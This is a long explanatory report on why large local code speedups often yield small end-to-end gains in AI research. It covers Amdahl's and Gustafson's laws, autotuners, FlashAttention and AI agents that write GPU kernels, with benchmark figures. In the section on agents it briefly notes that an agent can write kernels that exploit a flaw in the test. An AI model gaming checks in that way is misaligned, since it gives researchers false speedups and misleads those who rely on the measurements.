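# How much local code speedups accelerate AI research as a whole

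## What a local speedup is and how to calculate its effect on the whole

A local speedup is the old running time of one piece of code divided by its new running time. In AI research, that code often does a neural network's arithmetic on specialized chips, and AI agents (language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision) now make such code faster. Faster code makes experiments quicker and cheaper, so these speedups affect forecasts of how fast AI will advance. But a large local speedup can have a small effect on the whole. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its agent sped up a vital routine in Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

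The two figures are consistent, and the arithmetic that connects them also applies at larger scales, such as a training run, a researcher's week or a company's whole research programme.

### From the chip to the research cycle

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. A GPU's work is divided into kernels. The chipmaker NVIDIA defines a kernel as a function that N threads (parallel strands of execution) each run once, at the same time. A kernel usually performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and a model's calculation uses many kernels in sequence.

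Training consists of steps, each made up of many kernels. *First Steps*, part of The Ultra-Scale Playbook by the AI company Hugging Face, lists three parts of a typical training step on a single GPU. First, a forward pass turns inputs into outputs. Then a backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, an optimization step uses the gradients to update the weights. A training run repeats this process many times, which for large models takes weeks on thousands of GPUs.

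The run is one step in the research cycle, in which someone has an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the code, evaluates the result and decides what to try next. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a small version of this cycle, in which an AI agent edits a kernel and a fixed program checks and times the result. Each cycle takes about 90 seconds: 30 for the agent's reasoning and editing, 30 for checking correctness and 30 for timing. If the agent reasoned and edited instantly, the cycle would still take 60 seconds, so it would run only 1.5 times as fast.

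### Amdahl's law

The general form of that calculation is Amdahl's law. Take the old running time of the whole job as 1, and let p be the share of it that goes into the part under improvement. The rest takes 1 − p and does not change. If the part becomes s times faster, its time falls from p to p/s, and the whole job now takes (1 − p) + p/s. The end-to-end speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

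S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Jaber and Jaber use this formula to decide which kernels their agent should work on. Suppose a kernel accounts for 60% of the running time and becomes 1.5 times as fast. The new time is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 of the original, so the job runs 1.25 times as fast. If the kernel accounts for only 5%, the same speedup gives a new time of 0.95 + 0.033 = 0.983, and the job runs about 1.02 times as fast. The paper gives 1.03 for this case, slightly more than its formula yields. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.05 for the 5% kernel.

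| Share of old running time (p) | Part 1.5 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.43 | 5.26 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

Making one part of a job 50 times faster instead of 10 saves little extra time unless that part takes up most of the job. The formula can also show how much of the original time a part took. If a 23% kernel speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must have originally taken roughly 5% of that time.

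The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) made the original argument without a single equation, against the view that real progress now required machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went into "data management housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought that a dedicated machine might halve this share but would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold the gain to between five and seven times, whatever happened to the rest. (A share of 20% gives the ceiling of five.)

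When several parts change at once, each gets its own share and its own speedup:

S = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + … )

The shares add up to 1, and an unchanged part has a speedup of 1. AMD's *Deep Dive into Primus*, the chipmaker's account of its own training software, provides figures for an example. In one profile of GPU time, matrix multiplication takes 67.4%. Attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, takes 19.5% in the backward pass and 7.5% in the forward pass, and everything else takes 5.6%. AMD's newer attention kernels cut the backward time by 75% and the forward time by 47%, which are local speedups of 4 and about 1.9. If both speedups applied in full to this profile, the total time would fall to 0.674 + 0.049 + 0.040 + 0.056 = 0.819 of its old value, an overall speedup of 1.22. Matrix multiplication would then take 82% of the remaining time, and even removing attention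 entirely would speed up the whole by only a further factor of 1.12.

*rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) compared the law with measurements from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Zehnder wrote a faster kernel for the routine that calculates how much credit each action deserves. With a fairly large network, the routine had taken about 2.2% of the update time, and the new kernel made the whole update about 1.02 times as fast. With a much smaller network, it had taken 10 to 15%, and the update became 1.11 to 1.16 times as fast. Both results are close to the maximum the formula allows. They also depend on the baseline, which was a slow loop that several popular libraries use. A better-written baseline took less than 0.1% of the larger network's update time, and any gain from replacing it was too small to distinguish from noise.

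### Where the law overstates the gain

The formula holds only under conditions that real programs often break. Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) list them in *KernelOPT*: a single part is replaced in an otherwise unchanged run, the parts execute one after another, and p and s are measured on the same inputs in the same setting. Their own system uses a team of agents to rewrite the kernels of whole models. In one case, a kernel ran 30.75 times as fast in isolation, but the complete program ran at 0.994 times its old speed. The formula cannot give an S below 1 when s is above 1, so the measurements must have broken at least one condition. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the overhead of launching kernels and of converting data between layouts can contribute, but they did not measure either. Their isolated and complete tests can also have different baselines.

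More generally, because computers run many tasks at once, the time a task takes matters only if something else has to wait for it. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of a loading animation that runs for as long as a file is downloading. Drawing the animation faster will not make the file arrive sooner. The paper also describes a small program in which two functions run side by side, one for about 6.7 seconds and the other for about 6.4. A standard profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, assigned 55% of the total to the longer function, which by Amdahl's formula implies a maximum speedup of 2.2 times. But removing that function entirely would improve performance by at most 4.5%, because the program would still have to wait for the shorter one. Removing the shorter one would gain nothing. Engineers call the chain of tasks that determines the finishing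 time the critical path, and only speeding up tasks on that path can shorten the job.

Training code overlaps work on purpose. While the GPUs compute one step, other processors can load the data for the next. *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Distributed Deep Learning Frameworks on GPUs* (2017) therefore writes the average time of a step as a maximum:

step time = max(GPU time + communication time, data-loading time)

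When loading runs in parallel with everything else and takes less time, faster loading saves no time. *ScaleFold* (2024), a project to speed up the training of the protein-structure model AlphaFold, applied the same kind of overlap to gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients. It rescheduled the main calculation in clipping to run entirely while the GPUs were communicating with each other. A faster kernel for that calculation would then have saved no time.

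Tasks that overlap can slow each other down because they compete for the same chip. In one test with a 13-billion-parameter language model in *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025), communication slowed the calculation kernels by 40%. The job took 45% longer than it would have with perfect overlap and no competition.

One remedy is to count only exposed time, the part of a kernel's running time that no other work hides. *MegaOps* (2026) does this by starting each kernel's share only when all earlier kernels have finished. Curtsinger and Berger's profiler estimates a speedup's effect by experiment. Whenever a chosen line of code runs, the profiler pauses everything else, which has the same relative effect as making that line faster, and then measures the change in the program's rate of progress. In some programs, they found that speeding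 up certain lines would slow the whole program down, because the faster line interfered more with the critical path.

### Larger tasks in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes the job's size is fixed, so it can understate the value of a speedup. Denning (1988) recounts in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories then reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on 1,024 processors for three physical simulations. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these programs was serial, which would limit the speedup to about 110 to 200 times under Amdahl's formula.

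Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained the difference. Outside academic research, people with a larger machine almost always enlarge the problem, refining the grid or simulating more time steps until the run takes about as long as before. Start-up, loading and other serial work stay roughly the same size as the task grows. If q is the share of the new run's time spent in the accelerated part, the work done in the same time rises by a factor of (1 − q) + q × s.

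Some AI experiments fit this description well. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Jaber and Jaber modeled their work on, an agent tests each change to a training script with a run of exactly five minutes. As an invented example, suppose loading and evaluation take two of those minutes and training takes three, and that training then becomes 10 times faster. Repeating the old experiment would take 2.3 minutes, a speedup of 2.17 times. If the run still lasts five minutes, its three minutes of training do as much as 30 minutes did with the old code. The old code would have needed 32 minutes for that larger experiment, so the speedup is 6.4 times.

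The two answers are consistent because they measure different jobs. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the laws are identical, and Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, rewrites Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form. At the old speed, the enlarged experiment would take 32 minutes, with 30 of them (94%) spent on training, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 6.4. Gustafson's figure counts work done, so its usefulness depends on whether anyone had a use for the larger job. Ten times as much training may make an experiment more reliable without making it close to ten times as informative.

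### Time, throughput and cost

"Faster" can refer to the time until one result arrives, to throughput (the number of results per day) or to the cost of each result, and one can improve without the others. In Amdahl's 1967 paper, two processors that share a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, so each result would cost about 22% more. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which lets the same machines complete more tasks even though no single task gets quicker. Renting ten times as many GPUs may produce a result sooner without making it any cheaper. A faster kernel can lower the cost of a run that finishes overnight, even if nobody is waiting for the result.

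Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and completes one experiment in that time: 4 hours for the idea, 6 for the code, 20 for training, 6 for evaluation and 4 for deciding what to do next. If training becomes 10 times faster, it takes 2 hours, the cycle shrinks from 40 hours to 22, and output rises to 1.8 experiments a week. Even if training were instantaneous, output would rise only to 2 experiments a week.

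Now suppose she had always worked on other experiments while the GPUs were busy. Each experiment took 20 hours of her time and 20 hours of GPU time, so she finished two a week. After the speedup, each run uses a tenth of the GPU time, and an idea can get its answer after 22 hours instead of 40. But she still finishes two experiments a week, because each one still takes 20 hours of her time.

She could instead follow Gustafson and enlarge the task, running ten versions of each idea in the 20 hours that one version used to take. Her GPUs would then complete twenty runs a week instead of two. But she would still have only two ideas a week, and she would have to evaluate ten results in the 6 hours she used to spend on one. The value of the extra runs depends on how well computing can replace a researcher's time, which economic models of research express as an elasticity of substitution.

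## What automatic tuning and hand-written kernels delivered before AI agents

Long before AI agents, engineers made numerical code faster by writing kernels by hand or building programs that search for fast versions. Their results give a rough idea of how much of a local speedup usually carries over to the whole job. Those results are also the baseline for agents, which now start from code that experts and search programs have already improved.

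### How autotuning works

Two matrices can be multiplied by thousands of different programs that give the same answer, apart from rounding, but run at very different speeds. If each matrix has 1,024 rows and columns, the simplest program has three nested loops and performs about a billion multiplications. A programmer can put the loops in any of six orders, and can also cut the matrices into tiles, blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, so that the chip reuses each number several times before fetching another. If each loop's tile size can be any power of two from 1 to 1,024, there are 1,331 combinations of tile sizes, or about 8,000 versions with the six orders. Fusion adds more versions by having one kernel do both the multiplication and the operation that follows it, which saves a trip to main memory.

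Autotuning is a search through such versions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, write the problem as:

best choice = the s that minimizes f(g(e, s))

Here e is the operation, s is one set of choices about loops, tiles and so on, g(e, s) is the resulting program, and f gives that program's running time on the chip. Nobody has a formula for f, but a tuner can measure it. The tuner generates a candidate program, times it, records the result and tries another. When its budget runs out, it keeps the fastest program.

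A single GPU operation can have billions of candidate programs, and compiling and running one takes a few seconds. At two seconds each, testing a billion would take more than 60 years. Later tuners therefore train a statistical model to predict which programs will be fast, and time only the most promising ones.

### From ATLAS to Ansor

Computing hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, but tuning software by hand for a new processor often took more than a year, according to a presentation on Netlib, an online collection of numerical software. In the late 1990s, ATLAS and FFTW automated this work. ATLAS, which handles linear algebra, times matrix multiplication with different tile sizes and loop structures on the user's own machine. FFTW, which computes Fourier transforms to break a signal into frequencies, times different ways of splitting a large transform into smaller ones. Chen and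 colleagues class both as black-box tuners, which learn about candidate code only by running it. Much of the benefit was saved engineering time, since nobody had to retune the library by hand for each new chip.

Halide, a language for image processing, separated the definition of a calculation from its schedule, the choices about order, tiling and storage. Its automatic scheduler builds a program one decision at a time. After each decision, a learned model estimates which partial programs will turn out fast, and the scheduler drops the rest. Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ansor*, found a weakness in this approach. They trained a model on 20,000 complete programs and used it to compare unfinished ones. When few decisions had been made, the model did no better than chance, so this kind of search can easily discard the start of an excellent program.

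*TVM* (2018) applied Halide's separation to neural networks. For each operation, a developer writes a template that lists the adjustable choices, and a tuner called AutoTVM searches them. AutoTVM uses a model that predicts a program's speed in 0.67 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than measuring it. A billion predictions would still take over a week, so AutoTVM tries only some of the programs. It moves from each program to a similar one, mostly accepting changes that the model predicts will help, then times a batch of the best candidates along with a few random ones. The timings are used to improve the model for the next round. Chen and colleagues found that, on one GPU, this method produced operations twice as fast as random search did.

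TVM's kernels ran faster than those in cuDNN, NVIDIA's hand-tuned library, on most layers of a standard image network. Whole networks compiled with TVM ran 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast on a GPU as in existing frameworks. The 3.8-fold speedup came from a game-playing network with an unusual kind of convolution (an operation that slides a small filter across an image), which cuDNN handled badly. All these tests measured inference, the running of a finished network, so they provide little direct evidence about training.

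*TVM* also gives a clear example of Amdahl's law. Moving most of a network's convolutions from a small processor to a custom accelerator made those convolutions run 40 times as fast. But the accelerator could not perform the network's other operations, so these stayed on the processor and limited the speedup of the whole network.

By 2020, TVM's templates ran to more than 15,000 lines of code, and each covered only the program structures its author had anticipated. Ansor uses no templates and instead applies general rules to generate program outlines. It fills in details such as tile sizes at random, then mutates and recombines the best complete programs. It also spends more search time on the parts where tuning is likely to speed up the whole network most. ResNet-50, an image network, has 29 distinct parts to tune, and Ansor moves on from a part when further tuning stops reducing the network's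 total running time.

On single operations, Ansor's programs ran 1.1 to 22.5 times as fast as those of earlier search systems on an Intel processor. The largest gains came where those systems lacked a basic technique, such as splitting a sum across processor cores. On whole networks, Ansor's programs ran up to 21.8 times as fast as AutoTVM's, but compared with the best available alternative for each network, they ran at most 3.8 times as fast on the Intel processor, 2.6 times on an ARM processor and 1.7 times on an NVIDIA GPU.

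Later work has often reduced the number of measurements needed for tuning, which lowers its cost, but the tuned programs run about as fast as before. Ansor matched AutoTVM's result on the language model BERT after timing 496 programs, compared with 6,220 for AutoTVM. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) matches Ansor's quality with a tenth of the measurements.

### Autotuning across Google's chips

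The best evidence on whole workloads comes from XLA, the compiler Google uses for its tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips designed for neural networks. XLA normally makes its choices by fixed rules. An autotuner searches for better choices, both for single kernels and for a model's whole graph (its operations and the data passed between them). According to *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020), a kernel can have up to 500,000 valid tile sizes, and a program up to 2^40,000 ways of fusing its operations.

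That paper reports speedups of up to 25% on some production models. *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* (Ilbeyi, Roune and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of the tuner on 150 models, for training and inference. Compared with a compiler that Google's engineers had already optimized heavily, the best case ran 2.4 times as fast, and the average gain was 5%.

*TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google saved about 2% of all TPU computing time by tuning the tile sizes of its busiest kernels daily. Tuning whole computation graphs sped up some heavily used production models by 10 to 20%.

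*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Google has since built that automatically finds and tunes its most demanding training jobs. Tile tuning makes individual kernels 10 to 25% faster on average, while tuning compiler settings makes whole graphs 5 to 15% faster. Yet tile tuning accounts for only 20% of the chips saved and compiler settings for about 80%, because each kernel is a small part of its graph. If kernel speedups of the same size produced the earlier 2% saving, the tuned kernels would have taken only about 10 to 22% of TPU time.

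Even small percentage speedups save a great deal across so many chips. Cano and colleagues estimate that tuning saves 8 to 30 times what it costs to run. But keeping the savings takes continual work, since Google's engineers change the compiler every day. Of the tuned graph settings in use on a given day, the system had had to update between 20% and 60% after such changes.

Loss of accuracy also limits the gain. Changing the tile size changes the order in which a chip adds numbers, which affects rounding. In one case, a single tile change reduced a model's accuracy by 2%, and four such changes together reduced it by 20%. The system produces tuned settings for jobs that make up about 70% of TPU training time, though not all of those jobs use them. The owners of jobs that make up another 20% have opted out, mainly because they worry about numerical stability.

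When the tuner finds something that helps many models, Google's engineers try to build it into the compiler's standard rules. Everyone then gets the gain, which leaves less for later tuning to improve. Graph tuning gave smaller speedups on two types of chip where the compiler's predictions were already good.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, the best-documented hand-written kernel, speeds up attention by cutting memory traffic. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), attention calculates an N × N table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. An operation called softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and attention uses these weights to combine information from the tokens. Standard code writes the table of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads them back to combine the information.

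That movement takes most of the time. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 GPU transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, while its on-chip memory transfers about 19. But each of the GPU's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. One table for 1,024 tokens needs 2 megabytes at two bytes per entry, and a model calculates many such tables.

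FlashAttention works through the table in tiles that fit on the chip and never stores the whole of it. Softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on every score in its row. For a row with largest score m, the weight of a score x is e^(x − m) / ℓ, where ℓ is the sum of e^(x − m) over the row. The kernel therefore keeps a running m and ℓ, and corrects them as each new tile arrives:

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + e^(m_tile − m_new) × ℓ_tile

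Suppose a row holds the scores 1, 2 and 4, and the first tile contains only 1 and 2. After that tile, the running maximum m is 2 and the running sum ℓ is e^(−1) + 1 = 1.368. The next tile raises m to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(−2) and adds 1, which gives 1.185, the same number as calculating the whole row at once. The kernel corrects its partial output in the same way, so the final answer is exact.

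The backward pass of training needs the table again, and FlashAttention recalculates it from the inputs because that is quicker than fetching a stored copy. In a test with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. Running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a local speedup of 5.7. The highest speedup Dao and colleagues report for attention in GPT-2 is 7.6.

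They also timed complete training runs, on eight A100s:

| Training job | Baseline code | Baseline time | With FlashAttention | End-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 512 tokens | NVIDIA's record entry | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
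| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

Much of the spread comes from the baselines. Even without FlashAttention, Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, was about twice as fast as Hugging Face's code. A team that moved from Hugging Face's code to FlashAttention would have sped up training by a factor of three or more, but switching to Megatron-LM alone could have saved over half as much time. For BERT-large, the baseline was the code NVIDIA had used to set a speed record in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's engineers had already worked hard on attention, and Dao and colleagues built their kernel from one of NVIDIA's.

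The end-to-end speedup also depends on attention's share of the training time. When a text doubles in length, the attention table quadruples while most of the model's other work only doubles. The GPT-2 runs used texts twice as long as the BERT run, so attention took a larger share of their time. Amdahl's law gives rough estimates of these shares. If Megatron-LM's attention was as slow as the standard code, a local speedup of 5.7 and an end-to-end speedup of 1.7 imply that attention took about half of GPT-2 medium's training time. For BERT-large, a local speedup of 3 would imply a share of about 20%.

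### Later versions of FlashAttention

FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among a GPU's processors, and later versions targeted NVIDIA's newer chips. The latest, FlashAttention-4, is for the Blackwell generation, which doubled the rate of matrix multiplication, but the circuits that calculate exponentials improved more slowly (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The exponentials in softmax and traffic in the chip's shared memory therefore became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 approximates exponentials with polynomials, skips some of the corrections to the running totals, and overlaps softmax with matrix multiplication. According to *AVO* (2026), separate groups of threads in the kernel multiply matrices, calculate weights and correct the running output.

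Improvements on FlashAttention-4 are now often small. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, raised average throughput by 7.3% across 24 cases from its own benchmark. The largest gain was 13%, in the forward pass when every token can attend to every other. Their kernel's forward pass was 1.5% slower with causal attention, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2.

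Larger gains are still possible with less precise arithmetic. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and reaches up to 2.13 times the forward throughput. The smaller numbers speed up the two matrix multiplications in attention but not the softmax between them, so Amdahl's law applies even inside this one kernel. The paper separately times the kernel alone, attention with the layers around it, and a complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model.

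### Proebsting's law

In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a gain of about 3.9% a year. This estimate, known as Proebsting's law, was rough. He assumed that turning on a compiler's optimizations made a typical program four times as fast, and that this gain, equal to two doublings, had taken about 36 years of research. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) compares the estimate with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

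By Proebsting's measure, the 5% average speedup from Google's autotuner equals about 15 months of compiler progress. FlashAttention's 1.7-fold speedup over Megatron-LM equals nearly 14 years, but no compiler produced it. Dao and colleagues note that compilers could already fuse simple operations, but training code still had to store the intermediate results for the backward pass. FlashAttention removed that need by changing the algorithm. Proebsting's method would not count that change, because it compares the same program with optimizations on and off.

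Proebsting suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers productive, and a 2022 essay, also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, quotes this remark. Automatic tuning partly answers his suggestion, since ATLAS and AutoTVM both aimed to save engineers from tuning code by hand. Some of the other objections appear in Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015), a blog post with readers' comments. Chip designers build some optimizations into hardware, so compiler research contributes to gains that people credit to the chips. And 3 or 4% a year saves a lot of time and energy when enough machines run the code, as Google's returns from tuning confirm.

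Optimization can also make practical work that was once too slow or too large to attempt. A speedup ratio can't measure this gain, because the old code has no running time to compare. For example, a single attention table at 16,384 tokens and two bytes per entry takes about half a gigabyte, 256 times as much as at 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention never stores the table, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

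Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention on Path-X, an artificial task in which a model receives an image of 128 × 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and must decide whether a path connects two points. Every earlier transformer (the type of network built around attention) had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing, which gives 50%. A transformer with FlashAttention reached a modest 61.4%.

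The benefits on ordinary text were less dramatic. GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days with a context of 4,096 tokens, while Megatron-LM took 4.7 days with a context a quarter as long. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 18.2 to 17.5 with the longer context. On legal case classification, a model's score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384. On hospital records, the score rose from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384, with a dip in between.

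Gustafson's approach of counting the larger job captures part of this, since the old code could have trained on somewhat longer texts with more compute. But it gives no way to value the first model that can do a task at all. For AI research, such cases may matter more than hours saved on existing experiments, because they change which experiments people can run.

### Do agents replace compilers or need them?

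The FlashAttention paper acknowledged that each new variant of attention needed a new kernel in a low-level language, which took a great deal of engineering and might need rewriting for the next chip. The paper expressed hope for a compiler that would produce such kernels from simple descriptions. In 2026, AI agents began to offer another way to produce them, and compiler developers started to ask whether their work was still necessary.

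The case for replacing ML compilers with AI agents, as maderix puts it in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, is that an engineer can give an agent the specification of an operation and the target hardware, and let it write the GPU code directly. Meta already uses agents this way in production, and kernel development time there has fallen from weeks to hours.

*Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes TVM's developers, who argue that without shared infrastructure, agents would have to reinvent it for every kernel. An agent's search takes time and money, and it can end in a poor solution or incorrect code. A shared intermediate representation lets tools check each candidate for errors in memory access or synchronization with little computation. This representation is the form into which a compiler translates a program before generating machine code. TVM's developers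 imagine a future in which "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", only the tools to understand and verify programs.

Apache TVM (2026) argues that a compiler can safely hide hardware details when both the kernel and the chip are mature. Apache TVM's TIRx language is built on this principle. For new kernels on new chips, it leaves more of those details to the programmer, whether a person or an agent.

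The AI company Together reached a different conclusion about intermediate representations when it built an agent-based compiler for inference. Its agents found faster programs when they had full access to the source code, because the intermediate representation could not express some of the best optimizations. Barber reports that the agents spent about 20% of their time reading source code to work out what ran when, effort that an intermediate representation should have saved. Together still relied on careful measurement and on a formula that, much like AutoTVM's model, ruled out bad configurations before any agent started work.

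OpenAI is changing the compiler for Triton, a widely used language for GPU kernels, to suit agents. The compiler used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a single combined instruction, which is fast but skips a rounding step and so can change the result. OpenAI's engineers removed the automatic replacement and used the company's coding agent to write the instruction into the kernels that relied on it. When a compiler applies fewer hidden rules, a small edit to a kernel is less likely to have a large and unexpected effect, which makes it easier to search for faster kernels.

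Barber, who works at Meta, thinks people are taking compilers apart and keeping the useful pieces, but is reluctant to name a winner because the agents keep changing. Together found that giving its agents a library of background knowledge reduced their speedups by 25 to 31%. Starting them with expert-written strategies also did worse than simply asking them to "make this forward pass as fast as possible". Barber says both kinds of help had been standard advice about six months earlier.

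## How AI agents speed up kernels, and how the gains are measured

Like AutoTVM, an AI agent searches for fast kernels by trying programs and measuring their speed. But an autotuner chooses among options its designers defined, while an agent can write any program, including one that uses a better algorithm or one that exploits a flaw in the test. Reported speedups are therefore much larger for agents than for autotuners, and the agents' figures need more careful interpretation.

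### The agent's loop

A typical task starts with a short program in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 250 such programs. The agent decides which operations to rewrite, writes kernels for them, compiles the result and fixes any errors. A test program then runs the old and new code on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a set tolerance, and times both. A profiler can show the agent what is slowing the kernel down, such as waiting for memory. The agent then revises its code and repeats the process.

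Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, describe one such search at Stanford, for a convolution that PyTorch ran in 1.41 milliseconds. The first kernel took 7.02 milliseconds, and a change to the way it read memory slowed it to 7.54. Turning the convolution into a matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, which the GPU has special circuits for, then cut the time to 3.46. In the fourth round, the researchers supplied an idea of their own and an existing kernel to start from. By the sixth, after two changes that avoided repeating index calculations, the time was 1.37 milliseconds, slightly faster than PyTorch. The best kernel eventually ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

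Much of the loop's time goes to testing. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run of 40 attempts at a single problem, calls to the language model took about 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling took 79%. By Amdahl's law, a model that answered instantly would have made this loop only 1.27 times as fast, while testing tools that ran 10 times faster would have made it 3.5 times as fast. The split varies with the model, the chip and the problem. In Jaber and Jaber's loop, the agent took a third of the time.

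Agents can also get more from each attempt. Hari and colleagues tested a small model, GPT-5-mini, on 59 KernelBench problems. When it wrote low-level code, its kernels averaged only 0.40 times PyTorch's speed. With the same number of attempts, the average rose to 1.27 times when the model wrote in a compact language whose compiler rejects many invalid designs before anything runs. Adding an estimate of the fastest time the hardware allowed, which showed how much improvement was still possible, raised the average to 1.56 times.

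### Results from 2025 and 2026

KernelBench has 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. Its score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a kernel gives correct outputs and runs more than p times as fast as the baseline. In February 2025, models with one attempt per task beat plain PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. With repeated revisions based on feedback from compiling, running and profiling, the share of successes rose from 12% to 43% on single operations, from 36% to 72% on sequences and from 12% to 18% on whole networks.

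Three months later, the Stanford group reported kernels that matched or beat PyTorch's own, running 1.01 times as fast for matrix multiplication, 1.12 times for softmax and 4.84 times for layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values. The agents proposed ideas in ordinary language, wrote several kernels for each idea, and used the fastest as starting points for the next round.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *CompoundingKernel*) at Amazon ran the largest recent search, with more than a thousand agents working at once on the SOL-ExecBench benchmark. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026, *SOL-ExecBench*) built this benchmark at NVIDIA from 235 pieces of 124 AI models. For each problem, a controlling agent reads an archive of every correct kernel so far, picks one to build on and gives another agent a single change to try. By November 2026, the search had produced a correct kernel for every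 problem. On the 209 problems in the three public collections that the researchers entered, the kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline on average.

The archive keeps slow kernels as well as fast ones, because a slow design can have more room to improve. On one problem, the best line of kernels had reached 9.7 times the baseline's speed. An agent then rewrote the attention code for newer circuits on the chip, and the speed fell to 1.5 times the baseline. The next agent found the cause and raised the speed to 7.1 times. Another agent combined the new attention code with the best kernel at the time and reached 14.0 times, and later kernels built from that version reached 27.4 times.

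Expert advice can still help agents write faster kernels. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents explanations of how experts had designed kernels for 26 tasks, but not the experts' code. For three frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the average speedup rose from 1.69 to 2.49, so the advice made their kernels about 1.5 times as fast. Qu and colleagues made their agents consult general reference documents instead. Over 233 problems, those agents' kernels were about 2% slower than those of agents without this requirement, a difference that could easily be chance. The results may differ because the advice in *D2K-Bench* described a good design for the exact task.

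Anthropic has reported much larger figures. In April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave a best speedup of 399 times on a kernel task. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 190 times with the standard scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) and 427 times with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold therefore made more difference than changing the model.

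The results table does not identify the baseline, but it does give the human effort that Anthropic considers equivalent to different speedups: one hour for 4 times, eight hours for 200 times and 40 hours for 300 times. If a person can make a program 200 times faster in eight hours, the original must have been very slow. Another 32 hours of work makes it only 1.5 times faster again.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reported speedups of 431 times for Mythos 5 and 372 times for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic no longer relied on these tasks to judge risk, because recent models had passed its thresholds on almost all of them. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, published in September, has no section on these tasks.

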